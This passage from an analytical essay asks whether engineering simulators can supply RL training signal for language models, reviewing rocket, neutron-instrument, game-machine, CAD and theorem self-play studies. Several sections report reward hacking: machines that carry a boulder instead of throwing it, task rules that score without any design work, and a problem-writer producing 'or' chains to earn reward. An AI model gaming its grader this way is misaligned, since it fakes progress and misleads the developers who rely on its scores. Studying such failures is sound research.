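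Otherwise, developers are bringing the tools closer to the model. *Alpha-RTL* runs them while the model works on each new circuit, and OpenAI depended on them for AMD's circuits. Synopsys has an interest in Bali's claim that its products are the ground truth, but the academic groups have no such interest and also chose to rely on the tools. This evidence supports using stand-ins to reduce the number of tool runs. It doesn't rule out Musk's prediction, because none of these studies tried to produce a finished chip without the tools.

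Musk repeated in the interview that reality is the final judge, and Patel objected that a model could still fool people about what it had done. Without tools, a designer would find out whether a design worked only when the finished chips came back from the factory, months later and at great expense. If a model could predict every result of the Cadence and Synopsys programs for some kind of circuit, those results would give it no new information, and the programs would no longer be useful for training it on that kind of circuit.

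## Mechanical and aerospace design, where simulators do the grading

The published experiments on physical design are far more modest than Musk's examples of rockets and cars. They involve hobby rockets, machines in a computer game, scientific instruments and single mechanical parts, and most of the models that researchers trained have 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some graders measure how well a design works, while others compare it with an existing design. Some researchers used the grade to update the model's parameters, and others only let the model read the results and repair its design.

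### RocketBench

*LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) introduces RocketBench, which connects language models to RocketPy, a simulator that has predicted the peak altitude of documented test flights to within 2%. The model fills in a form with 28 settings, including a commercial motor chosen from a list, the sizes and materials of the body and fins, the parachutes, and the tilt and heading of the launch rail. Fixed rules reject impossible designs, such as a body narrower than its motor, and a separate calculation checks whether the rocket would break in flight.

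The first task comes from a student competition, and the goal is to reach 10,000 feet (3,048 m). The score out of 100 is

50A + 10S + 10D + 15C + 15V

- A is 1 minus the altitude error, as a fraction of the target.
- S is 1 if the rocket stays intact and 0 if it breaks.
- D falls from 1 to 0 as the landing point moves from the launch site to 914 m away.
- C falls from 1 to 0 as the cost rises from nothing to $1,000.
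- V falls from 1 to 0 as the landing speed rises from 0 to 25 metres per second.

In the second task, the rocket has to land on a target 5.66 km away. Distance from the target counts for 75 points, staying intact for 15, and cost and landing speed for 5 each. (The paper's printed formula gives only 5 points for staying intact, but that would cap scores at 90, and Simonds reports scores up to 95.6.) The rocket has no steering, so the model has to aim it with the rail and the choice of motor and parachutes.

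Simonds tested four leading models from early 2025. Before each new attempt, a model received the simulated results of all its earlier ones. For comparison, he gave a person with several years' experience in university rocketry competitions ten attempts at each task.

| | Altitude task | Landing task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, first attempt | 44.27 | 46 |
| Expert, best of ten | 76.57 | 91.60 |
| Best untrained model, average attempt | 62.14 | 31.21 |
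| Best untrained model, best of ten attempts without feedback | 69.69 | 60.11 |
| Best untrained model, best score with feedback | 75.73 | 71.78 |
| Small model after RL, best score | 79.98 | 95.6 |

Simonds's conclusion that untrained models struggle to improve a design from simulation results is too harsh for the altitude task. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 raised its score from 63 to 75 in nine rounds, and after 30 rounds it was less than a point behind the expert's best. Feedback also helped more than taking the best of ten separate attempts. The conclusion fits the landing task better, since the best model there finished 20 points behind the expert and scores rose and fell from round to round.

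He then trained Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with 64 attempts per update. Its average score rose from 19 to 76 over 50 updates on the altitude task, and from 2 to 94 over 84 updates on the landing task. He estimated that the model needed about 3,000 simulations to outperform the expert. Its best rocket landed within 12 m of the target.

By the end of training, the model's average attempt was about as good as the expert's best on altitude and better on landing, so Simonds did not just pick the luckiest of several thousand designs.

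The margins are still small in engineering terms. The 3.4-point gap between the model and the expert on the altitude task is equivalent to about $230 of cost, 210 m of altitude, or a landing 5.7 m/s slower. On the landing task, the 4-point gap corresponds to roughly 300 m, at about 75 m per point. If the wind is 1 m/s stronger than the simulator assumed, a rocket that takes five minutes to descend under its parachute drifts about that much further.

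The expert was also one person with ten tries, and improved from 44 to 77 points in five of them. The human learned far faster per simulation. A supporter of the engineering argument can reasonably reply that this doesn't matter when simulations take almost no compute, as is the case for model rockets.

A more serious problem for the argument is that Simonds scored the model on the same tasks it trained on. He reports no test with a different target or wind after training, so the model may have learned one good rocket design for each task and very little about designing rockets. He also didn't compare it with an ordinary optimisation program given the same 3,000 simulations. Engineers have used such programs for decades, and one might have found an equally good rocket without a language model.

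In *RocketSmith*, Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) tackled the same kind of problem with real rockets. They noted the weakness that Simonds had found and built an agent that leaves the numerical work to tools, including the flight simulator OpenRocket and software that estimates the weight of 3D-printed parts. Four rockets designed with it all flew stably, and the team recovered two of them fit to fly again. The rockets reached 80% of the altitude that the system had predicted, which *RocketSmith* generously describes as consistency between simulation and experiment. In RocketBench, a design that misses the altitude by 20% loses 10 points, about three times the trained model's lead over the expert. The simulator and the rockets were different, so the flights don't measure RocketPy's error, but they suggest that a three-point lead in simulation could easily disappear in flight.

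### A better-controlled test

*NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) has the controls that RocketBench lacks, though it covers a different kind of hardware. Research centres fire beams of neutrons at materials to study their structure, and engineers design the instruments in simulation long before building them. *NeutronGym* turns McStas, the standard simulator for these instruments, into a training environment. In the main task, the layout is fixed and the model sets a few numbers so that the beam's width and spread come within 5% of a hidden design's. The model can test and revise its settings over ten turns.

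The reward gives partial credit. An attempt earns 0.25 for passing each of three preliminary checks (valid settings, a run that finishes, and enough simulated neutrons to measure). After that, the total rises as its worst error shrinks, reaching 0.875 at 10%, 1 at 5%, and the maximum of 1.25 at 2.5%.

| Method | Share of new problems solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, untrained | 11.3% |
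| The same model after RL | 76.7% (69.0% in a second run) |
| The same model after RL with pass/fail rewards only | 16.7% |
| Ordinary search, same number of simulations | 13–14% |
| Ordinary search, three times as many simulations | 73.7% |
| A hand-written optics formula | 27.7% |
| The formula, then ordinary search | 81.0% |
| Leading commercial models, untrained | 98–99% (first 100 problems) |

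This is good evidence for the weak conclusion that engineering feedback teaches models something. The test problems used settings outside the training range, and an ordinary search with the same number of simulations solved few of them. The model therefore seems to have worked out something like the optics formula from rewards alone. It learned little from pass/fail rewards, because in nearly every group of eight attempts, all eight received the same score.

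The same table shows limits to the benefit of training. Ordinary search matched the trained model when it could run three times as many simulations, and larger models solved almost everything with no training on the task. Those models had learned from a great deal of text and from their developers' own RL, so the comparison doesn't show that text is better training data than simulator feedback. It does show that an impressive gain in a small model can be in something larger models already do.

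Ding and Do also report that they came close to publishing a false success. In an earlier version of the environment, RL raised the pass rate from 18.0% to 98.7%. Then they found that a rule that used no model and just copied two limits printed in the problem passed 96.3%. They list nine such ways to score without designing anything, which led them to discard or set aside four versions of their tasks. Longer training also did not reliably improve results. On another set of new problems, the model solved 50.0% after 120 updates, 73.0% after 220 and 56.7% after 340, while the reward during training kept rising.

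### Machines built from parts

Deciding what to build is a much bigger job than choosing 28 settings, or three. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives models that job. Its environment, BesiegeField, runs on Besiege, a game in which players build machines out of parts such as blocks, wheels, hinges and springs. The model writes a program that starts from one block and attaches each new part to a named face of an earlier one. The game then simulates the machine, switching on powered parts on a fixed schedule so that the score depends on the structure rather than on clever control.

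The researchers trained Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters on two tasks, moving forward and throwing a boulder. The reward is

R = validity × performance

Validity is 1 if the program makes sense and the parts fit together, and 0 otherwise. Performance is the distance travelled or, for throwing, a combination of the boulder's distance and height. Because the two are multiplied, an otherwise excellent catapult with one misplaced hinge scores zero, as does a nonsensical program.

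A reward like that gives no signal until the model can build something that holds together. Zhang and colleagues therefore began with 9,982 example machines, each with written reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them, and the researchers kept only those that assembled and worked. RL worked better when it started from a model trained on these examples than from the original model, but training on the examples alone wasn't enough. So the experiment still needed synthetic text from a stronger model before the model could learn from graded attempts.

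The researchers also had to add penalties to the throwing task, because a machine can move a boulder a long way without throwing it, by letting it roll or by picking it up and driving off with it. They could see these tricks by watching the game, which is much easier than noticing that a simulated bracket has no protection against a sideways knock.

RL improved the best machine out of a fixed number of attempts, but the average score and the share of valid machines improved only on some tasks. These uneven gains matter less in design work, since an engineer needs only one good machine and the simulator can pick it out. A variant of GRPO, which rewards the model for its best result out of several, found strong designs more effectively.

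The kind of improvement is more discouraging. After training, the model moved supports and changed the orientation of parts, but it rarely came up with a different mechanism, and its designs became less varied. This falls short of Silver and Sutton's hope that learning from experience will carry models beyond human data. In a small study, people new to the game alternated between planning, quick trials and starting again from scratch, while the language models mostly kept editing their first idea.

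The game simplifies physics and leaves out material strength, manufacturing tolerances, safety margins and cost. Zhang and his co-authors caution against treating their results as direct evidence of real engineering ability.

### Grading a part against a known shape

Most of the RL on mechanical parts uses CAD data sets, and the rewards there work differently. Niu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intent to Execution*, give a typical formula for a model that writes code to build a part:

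R = E × (λ₁ × IoU + λ₂ × J)

- E is 1 if the code runs without an error and 0 if it doesn't.
- IoU, short for "intersection over union", measures how far the new part overlaps the correct one. It is the volume that lies inside both shapes divided by the volume that lies inside at least one of them.
- J is a score from GPT-4o, which reads the code and judges whether it matches the request.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the overlap and the judgement count.

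Models quickly learn to satisfy the first term of the reward. In TOOLCAD, the share of attempts that produced no valid part fell from 54% to under 2%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, though the trained model got the part right no more often than GPT-4o did. After RL, all the code from Joglekar and colleagues' small model ran on every test set. Its average overlap on the data set used for RL rose from 0.37 to 0.56, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.74 on its first try without special training. Once all the code runs, the first term no longer separates good attempts from bad ones, and any further learning has to come from the reward for shape.

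Overlap is a crude measure of whether a part works. The flat arm of the wall bracket is 100 mm long, 40 mm wide and 10 mm thick, with a 6 mm bolt hole through it. A copy without the hole has an overlap of 0.993, but nothing can be bolted to it.

A better design can also get a very low score. Suppose the model replaces the flat arm with a square steel tube, 30 mm on each side with walls 2 mm thick. The tube uses 44% less steel, and the bending stress at the wall drops from 150 to about 51 MPa. It is also as strong against sideways loads as against downward ones. But if the two arms share a centre line, their overlap is only about 0.07, so training would push the model away from the tube.

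Matching a reference shape differs from solving an open problem, which has no known answer to compare against. Grading requires the finished part before training starts, so a person must have designed it or a program must have generated it. The model learns to turn a drawing or description into CAD code, which is useful and probably necessary before it can design anything. This kind of grading is also hard to cheat, because the obvious way to score well is to reproduce the part.

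Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit in *ReCAD*. They had two descriptions of each part, a detailed one with dimensions and an abstract one. They used both for training on written examples but dropped the abstract ones from text-based RL, because several different shapes could satisfy the same abstract description and the reward recognised only one. Real engineering work usually starts from abstract requests.

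ReCAD's method for hard problems also depends on reference answers. When none of the model's attempts scores above a threshold, ReCAD shows it the reference code during some attempts and trains it to produce the resulting solutions without that help. This solves the problem of every attempt failing, but only where a reference answer already exists. ReCAD was much better than earlier methods at reconstructing shapes from pictures of parts like those in its training data, with a Chamfer distance (a measure of the gap between two surfaces) of 29.61, compared with 73.47.

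The approach remains common, and the reward in *ConCAD* (2026) also uses a reference program. Some graders for aerospace problems work without a reference. One task in *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a set of engineering problems for testing AI agents, is to plan a flight from the Earth to the Moon that delivers as much payload as possible. The grader recalculates the path and checks the fuel and altitudes, then scores the payload, so it can reward a route that nobody has thought of.

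### Feedback that improves the design and not the model

The 50 engineering briefs in Son and colleagues' Hephaestus-CCX test are open problems in this sense. The researchers chose them from 466 candidates found in patents, suppliers' data sheets, engineering standards and student competitions. Each brief states all its limits, and any shape that meets them passes.

Eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, produced 400 designs, and none met every requirement at the first attempt. After the models received one round of finite element results, one design in 400 met them all, and the average share of requirements met rose by 13.4 percentage points. Telling the models to think longer before submitting didn't reliably help, so the gain seems to come from the simulation results.

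In the longest run, GPT-5.5 met 38.8% of the requirements after two attempts and 60.5% after ten, while the time it spent on each brief rose from about 10 minutes to 68. Of the nine designs that finally passed, three had clearly better structures. For example, a steel column that had been too slender became a box of four braced members. A fourth design, a spacecraft panel, had always been strong enough, but an error in its mass properties made the first version weigh about 70 kg per square metre, compared with 4.2 kg after correction. The other five are the relabelled and simplified designs already described.

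The simulation results improved the designs but not the model, which read the results without training on them. With the same settings, GPT-5.5 met on average about 16% of the requirements on its first attempt, and it would start a fifty-first brief at about that level no matter how much it had repaired its designs for the first fifty. These repairs therefore don't show whether engineering feedback can replace text as training data.

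The same grader could in principle supply rewards, but none of the 400 first attempts passed, so a pass/fail reward would be nearly useless. Rewarding the share of requirements met would work better, though it might teach the model to simplify parts until they mesh easily. *PhyCAD* (2026) uses finite element results to train a CAD model with RL, and the trained model then writes designs without running simulations.

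### The newest models

Most of these comparisons use outdated models, but newer models haven't made open design problems easy. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 combinations of model and agent software on 26 tasks, mostly involving devices that guide light on a chip. The agents ran simulators, received scores for trial designs and revised the designs. In 16 tasks they had to find their own design, and in 10 they had to rebuild a published device. A design passed if it obeyed every rule and reached at least 95% of each performance target.

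The three best combinations passed 5 tasks each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a valid design for all 16 open tasks, but only 2 of those designs met the targets. For each task, it had about two hours, made about 25 trial submissions and cost about $37. More time might help somewhat. When the researchers gave a weaker model twice the time and 50% more trials, its valid designs rose from 3 to 6 out of 16.

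Commercial models probably did better on NeutronGym, where they solved 98–99% of the problems, because the search was smaller. They had to choose only three numbers in a fixed layout, while one of the optical tasks involves 6,000 possible holes, each either present or absent.

The project closest to Musk's examples is *RocketAgent* (2026), in which a coding agent carries out the preliminary design of a thrust chamber for a liquid-fuelled rocket engine. The agent simulates the fuel spray and combustion, then checks the chamber's strength, and drops a design as soon as one stage fails. In the example design, changing the ratio of oxidiser to fuel raised the number of workable cooling layouts from 0 out of 74 to 8 out of 70. The agent used the simulation results to guide this one design, but nobody trained it on them.

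In these experiments, training on open problems worked when the design consisted of a few settings or a handful of game parts. For more realistic problems, where several parts must fit together and carry loads, most researchers have so far used simulators only to repair designs.

| Study | Grader | Open or reference problem | What the feedback changed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simonds, RocketBench | Flight simulator | Open | The model | Best score 79.98 (expert 76.57) for altitude, 95.6 (expert 91.6) for landing |
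| Ding and Do, NeutronGym | Neutron simulator | Hidden design, but any match passes | The model | 11.3% to 76.7% of problems solved |
| Zhang and colleagues, BesiegeField | Game physics | Open | The model | Better best machine, mixed averages |
| Gong and colleagues, TOOLCAD | CAD program's reports and a trained judge | Reference | The model | 27.9% to 61.8% success, including training on recorded attempts |
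| Li and colleagues, ReCAD | Overlap and visual similarity | Reference | The model | Shape error 29.61, against 73.47 for earlier methods |
| Joglekar and colleagues, ORTHO2CAD | Overlap | Reference | The model | Overlap 0.37 to 0.56 |
| Joglekar and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Comparison with the input drawing | Reference | The design | Overlap 0.74 to 0.82 on the same test set |
| Son and colleagues, Hephaestus-CCX | Finite element analysis | Open | The design | 38.8% to 60.5% of requirements met, 9 of 50 designs passed |
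| Pak and colleagues, RocketSmith | Flight simulator, then real flights | Open | The design | Four stable flights, at 80% of the predicted altitude |
| Momeni and colleagues, PhysDesignBench | Mostly optical simulators | 16 open, 10 reference | The design | At most 5 of 26 tasks passed |

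## In what sense engineering problems never run out

Premise 4 holds that there will always be more engineering problems and that they will stay hard enough to teach a stronger model something. "Always more" can mean five different things:

- There are endless variants. Changing the load, length or material of a bracket gives a new problem.
- There are endless different kinds. Engineers keep running into problems that call for knowledge the earlier ones didn't.
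- There are endless problems at a difficulty the model can learn from, where some of its attempts succeed and others fail.
- There are endless problems with a reliable grader.
- There are endless problems that someone needs solved.

The claim about variants is clearly true, and there is a decent case for each of the others. But a useful training problem has to be new in kind, learnable and gradable, and an endless supply of problems with each property doesn't guarantee an endless supply with all three. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers and infinitely many primes, but 2 is the only even prime.

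### A million brackets and one engine

Suppose a program writes wall-bracket problems by choosing one of 100 loads, 100 arm lengths and 100 arm widths. That makes a million problems, and a simulator can grade all of them without anyone working out the answers first. For a plain flat arm, the bending formula used earlier gives the smallest thickness that keeps the stress within a limit σ:

t = √(6FL / (bσ))

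A steel arm 100 mm long and 40 mm wide, with a stress limit of 125 MPa, must be 10.95 mm thick to carry a load of 1,000 newtons and 11.01 mm thick to carry 1,010 newtons.

The first few thousand brackets can teach a model how thickness depends on load, length and width. After that, a new bracket only requires applying the same rule to new numbers. If the model passes 99.9% of the time, the verdicts on the last thousand brackets together carry at most about 11 bits of information, as much as eleven verdicts did when it passed half the time. The million problems also leave out sideways knocks, hot walls and loose bolts, because whoever wrote the program varied only three numbers.

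The cylinder walls of a new engine have to be thin enough to shed heat and thick enough to hold the pressure. A hotter burn may save fuel but wear out the valves, and a stiffer mount may stop one vibration but cause another. A designer who works through these tradeoffs in one engine learns things they would not learn from designing any number of brackets.

The engine is a poor training problem, though. If the grader only passes or fails the whole engine, a model that can't yet design engines will get the same failing score on every attempt and learn nothing. Developers would have to split the engine into parts and grade those, and some of the parts would be brackets. The engine would still add something, because each bracket's load and weight limit would come from the engine's requirements, and those limits would conflict.

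Research on AI agents makes much the same distinction. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of "environment scaling" for three different things: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under fixed rules, as the million brackets do, and building new worlds with different rules. According to the paper, agents trained in a narrow set of fixed environments often do far worse when the rules change.

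The best argument that new kinds of engineering problem will never run out is that new materials, manufacturing processes and operating conditions keep changing the constraints on designs, and that existing kinds of problem can be combined. Fifty types of requirement, taken three at a time, give 19,600 combinations, but a model learns something new from a combination only if the requirements affect each other. Strength, weight and heat affect each other, so designing a part that has to meet requirements for all three is a new problem. A model that can handle strength and colour separately can also handle them together, because they mostly don't affect each other.

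Web crawling, which Vedder calls a "Novelty Pump", had the advantage that nobody had to decide in advance what the next page would add. With generated problems, a person or program has to choose what to vary, and the kinds of problem are only as varied as those choices.

### What more problems and more kinds have added

A model can apparently learn a lot from very few problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model of 1.5 billion parameters on a single question about how fast the wind must blow to put a given pressure on a sail. Its score on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, almost as high as the 75.2% it reached when trained on 1,209 problems. Within 100 updates the model answered the training question correctly almost every time, but its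 test score kept rising slowly for more than a thousand updates after that.

The number of problems may still matter, because the same experiments suggest that the single question mostly drew out ability the model already had. Before training, the model could usually do every step of the question except the final cube root. Much of the gain, with one problem or with 1,209, came from the model learning to present its answers properly. Training that only encouraged more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, brought the score to 63.4%, so about 27 of the 38 points gained did not require a grader. When Wang and co-authors started from a model that had already learned to reason at length, the larger problem set had a clearer advantage over one problem. A developer with a strong model and a data shortage is closer to this second case.

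*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) designed a single problem that mixed several subjects. Training on it improved results in physics, chemistry and biology as well as mathematics, and worked better than training on larger data sets. The skills a problem exercises seem to matter more than the number of problems.

The clearest evidence on how the number of problem types affects training comes from *RLVE*, in which Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 programs that each generate one type of problem and check the answers. One gives the model a list to sort, and another differentiates a function and gives the model the derivative to integrate. Each program can produce unlimited problems, so variants of a type never run out. They held back 50 of the programs for testing and trained models on growing subsets of the rest, up to 256. Models did better on the unseen types as the number of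 training types grew.

They then took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on a large fixed set of problems. Training it on all 400 types of problem raised its average score across six tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing to train it on the fixed set raised the average by 0.49 points, with more than three times the computing power. This is decent support for a version of premise 4, since a model that had learned nearly all it could from one set of problems improved more when trained on a more varied set. But the gain was modest, and people had to write the 400 types by hand.

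*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found a similar advantage for variety. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on either 25,000 real problems from programming contests or 20,000 synthetic ones covering four types of exercise. The synthetic set gave better results on mathematics tests, which neither set covered, and on programming when the model had ten tries at each problem.

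The gains shrink as the number of environments grows. *Agent-World* (2026) trained models to use software tools in 0 to 1,978 environments and tested them on four kinds of task, including database work and web search. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the large jumps between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500. Nearly quadrupling the number after that helped less. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns with far fewer environments, because going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence, since the second step added only 10 environments and the first added 25. A survey, *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), also lists diminishing returns from simply adding more varied environments as a main challenge.

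These curves don't show that engineering has a limited number of kinds of problems. When one method produces all the environments, the later ones probably resemble the earlier ones, so the method can stop producing new kinds long before engineering runs out of them. The models were also small, and the tasks were not engineering. Still, the strong conclusion holds only if models keep learning about as much from each new kind of problem as from the last, and no published curve shows that.

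### Problems at a learnable difficulty

A model learns from a problem only if its attempts get different scores. The problem is therefore useful only while the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, or while partial credit gives its failed attempts different scores.

Developers who buy training problems specify this range. A Substack post by arjunjain1017 describes how Tandem, a company that makes CAD tasks for training models, sets their difficulty. Buyers usually want a "pass@10", the chance of at least one success in ten tries, of between 10% and 40%. If the model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then

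pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, so p = 1 − (1 − pass@10)^(1/10).

If a model's pass@10 is 20%, the probability that a single attempt succeeds is p = 1 − 0.8^(0.1) = 0.022, or about one in 45. The same formula gives the chance of at least one success in a group of attempts.

| pass@10 | Success per try | Chance of a success in 8 tries | Chance of a success in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 8% | 49% |
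| 20% | 2.2% | 16% | 76% |
| 40% | 5.0% | 34% | 96% |

With 8 tries per group and pass/fail grading, the model would learn nothing from five groups out of six on a problem in the middle of the buyers' range. With 64 tries, it could learn from three groups out of four. Buyers presumably accept such low success rates because problems that the model nearly always fails leave the most room for improvement. Tandem's graders give partial credit between 0 and 1, and usually count 0.9 as a pass, so failed tries can still get different scores.

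Whether a task falls within the buyers' range of success rates depends on the model. A model may solve a task 2% of the time today and 60% of the time after training, and the next model may start out at 95%. The task is the same, but it is now outside the range. So a stock of problems can run out as useful training data even though developers still have all of them.

Measurements of difficulty are also imprecise. Tandem runs each task 50 to 100 times. A task with a true success rate of 2.2% has a 33% chance of no successes in 50 runs and an 11% chance of none in 100, and would then look impossible.

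The best argument for an endless supply of learnable problems is that designers can often make the difficulty adjustable. In one of Tandem's tasks, the model gets a complex gear mechanism in pieces and the two-word instruction "Assemble this." Adding pieces makes the task harder, and joining some beforehand makes it easier. Zeng's programs adjust difficulty automatically. Each starts with its easiest problems, and whenever the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current level right, the program adds a harder level and eventually drops the easiest. This kept more problems in the useful range than any fixed difficulty did and led to better results on the unseen types of problem.

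Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that interactive environments in general stay valuable as models improve, unlike fixed data sets. They compare these environments to games that keep players of very different skill levels interested. Their company recruits engineers to build such environments, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

Changing a difficulty setting doesn't always give the model anything new to learn, however. Raising the bracket's load only makes the arm thicker. Tightening its weight limit makes the problem harder, but only up to a point. The flat arm that needs 10.95 mm of steel weighs about 344 grams. If the limit is 500 grams, almost any sensible design passes. At 347 grams, a flat arm has to be nearly perfect to pass, and below 344 grams no flat arm can. The model can still learn by finding a tube or a tapered arm, but each of those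 shapes has a minimum weight too, so eventually it is training to save only a few grams.

A list to sort can always be made longer, but physical designs run into limits set by the material. A single engineering problem therefore stays learnable over a narrower range than the comparison with games suggests, and the supply then depends on new kinds of problem or on larger ones such as the engine.

### Letting a model write the problems

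If people can't write suitable problems fast enough, a model might be able to. In the usual set-up, one copy of the model is rewarded for writing problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, while another copy tries to solve them. In principle both copies can keep improving without limit, but in practice they stall.

A system that writes its own problems can stop producing different ones. Li, He and colleagues (*R-Diverse*, 2026) studied a system that penalised its problem-writer for repeating itself. The problems came to require increasingly similar skills even though the penalty kept falling. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels share hardly any words but need the same calculation, as do problems about two brackets with different loads. The system typically stopped improving or got worse after three rounds.

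Li's group translated each question into a short program that solves it, compared the programs instead of the wording, and penalised questions that resembled those from any earlier round. With this fix, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.58 to 50.68 in three rounds and to 52.59 in five. The last two rounds added less than a quarter as much as the first three. The system had no outside grader and treated the model's most common answer as correct, which may partly explain the slowdown.

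Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, used a nearly perfect grader, the proof checker Lean, and trained for much longer than earlier work had. They started with 3,323 theorems to prove and a 7-billion-parameter model. Each round went as follows:

1. For every theorem that the model had not yet proved, the problem-writer wrote a related but simpler one.
2. The solver made eight attempts at each theorem, original or invented, and Lean checked them.
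3. The solver trained on its correct proofs of theorems that it got right at most half the time.
4. The writer earned 1 − s for each invented theorem, where s was the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver never succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30%. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored how relevant and how cleanly stated the theorem was, and that score multiplied the reward.

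A theorem that the solver proved once in eight attempts therefore earned the writer 0.875 before the guide's score.

Without the guide, the writer learned to exploit that rule by producing statements with long chains of alternatives joined by "or", which were hard enough to earn a reward but taught the solver little. These chains appeared in over 80% of its theorems, against less than 10% of the originals. The solver had more problems it could train on but proved fewer of the original theorems. A bracket-writer with the same reward could do this by adding arbitrary clearances and odd load cases until the success rate was right.

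| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% of the original theorems |
| No guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Writer never trained | Better than ordinary RL, but the solver soon mastered everything the writer could produce |
| No guide, and writer never shown the unproved theorems | No better than ordinary RL |

The ceilings come from fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of theorems proved so far. Bailey's group treats differences below 1.1 points with caution, so the guide's 1.6-point advantage is only just convincing. Showing the writer what the solver still couldn't do mattered more. A writer that aimed only for a target difficulty produced plenty of hard theorems, but they didn't help prove the original ones.

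The full guided method proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary RL never proved, though with about twice as many attempts. Its overall ceiling was about 7 points higher than that of ordinary RL. The method therefore extended what a model can learn from a fixed set of goals, but the extension was far from unlimited.

Training can also stall because the solver's output becomes too uniform. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a problem-writer kept making harder questions while the variety of the model's output collapsed. With one common RL method, Bailey's group found that this loss of variety led the solver to either always or never succeed on each theorem, which left the problem-writer with no reward to learn from.

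All of this is harder in engineering, because Lean can automatically check a proof of any statement written in it, while a bracket design has no built-in grader. Bailey and co-authors point out that for physical tasks the problem writer would have to supply a goal, a simulator and a reward. It would also have to avoid writing impossible problems, which was difficult even in mathematics. They began with 5,000 theorems that software had translated into Lean, and dropped about a third because another model judged that translation errors had made them impossible to prove.

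### The objection at the Grok 4 launch, and the reply from open problems

The xAI engineer at the Grok 4 launch expected hard problems with a reliable signal to become scarcer as models improve. He called this a data bottleneck that computing power alone would not remove.

His reasoning is easy to see for exam questions. Someone has to know the answer, so the hardest questions with a trustworthy answer are about as hard as experts can solve. As the model improves, it uses up the questions below that level, and nobody can write reliable harder ones.

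Faulty questions make this worse. Suppose 2% of the questions have a wrong reference answer, and the model always fails those. Faulty questions then account for about 4% of its failures if it also fails half of the sound ones, but 67% if it fails only 1% of the sound ones. In the second case, a developer who selects the questions that the model rarely passes, as buyers of training problems do, will mostly select faulty ones. Something like this may have happened to Grok. According to Wallstreetcn, Musk said in October 2026 that he had read Grok's RL logs and found correct answers marked wrong because the question was faulty, after which the model guessed frantically.

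Musk replied at the launch that reality would take over as the judge. The strongest form of this argument is about open problems. An engineer can weigh and test a bracket without knowing the lightest possible design. The grader therefore doesn't have to be smarter than the model, and a measured score can always be better.

Today's models still have plenty of hard engineering problems left to solve, so if reliable problems are running out for them, there must be another reason. None of the 400 first designs for Son's engineering briefs met every requirement, and GPT-6 Astra met the targets on 2 of 16 open optical tasks. According to Metacast's transcript of the launch, Musk said he would be "shocked" if Grok had not discovered new technologies by the end of 2026, but that September he still thought nobody had made AI excellent at real-world engineering.

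Once a trained model's attempts resemble each other, as in the earlier example of a thousand brackets, a simulator that grades them with a 5% error ranks them mostly by its own mistakes. The problem is still open in the sense that a better design exists, but the simulator can't identify it. Open problems in software should provide useful feedback for longer, because a developer can time a program thousands of times and average the results.

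Sina's article on Musk's September interview describes a similar limit for cars. If a model changes the braking code, passing tests show only that the code handles the inputs somebody thought of, which may not include a blocked camera or a worn actuator. Real-world results may be the ultimate test, but they are missing for most cases because real failures are rare and engineers can't repeatedly recreate extreme conditions.

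It is also hard to tell an unsolved problem from an impossible one. Tandem calls many of its tasks open-ended because many different designs can earn full marks, but it makes a reference solution for each task, which shows that the task can be done. When a problem has fixed requirements and no known solution, a model that fails every time may need more training, or the requirements may contradict each other. Scoring designs on a scale avoids this question, but someone has to choose the scale.

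*EdgeBench* (2026), by the Seed research group at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has the best data on how long models keep improving on open problems. It gave five models 134 long tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games, chosen so that no current model could reach the top score. Many of the tasks have no known best answer. The models could test their work freely and submit it to a hidden grader while they worked. Their parameters stayed fixed, so they could learn only within a single attempt, from the feedback they read.

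Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

very closely, where t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after 2 hours, 45.7 after 4 and 49.8 after 8. Putting those three scores into the formula gives a β of about 1.06, a t_mid of about 50 minutes and a ceiling of about 54 out of 100. The formula then predicts 51.3 after 12 hours, which is what the model scored. It also predicts that another 12 hours would add only 1.5 points.

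The model did learn from the feedback. On 17 of the tasks, one continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0, while the best of six separate 2-hour runs scored 36.1, so the gain didn't come only from extra attempts. But a given model makes most of its possible gains on a set of open problems fairly early, while still well below the top score. *EdgeBench* warns that the fitted ceiling applies to the range of times it measured and may not be an absolute limit. The ceiling also depends on the model. On 18 tasks where models started from similar scores, the gain in the first two hours roughly doubled every three months with successive generations of models.

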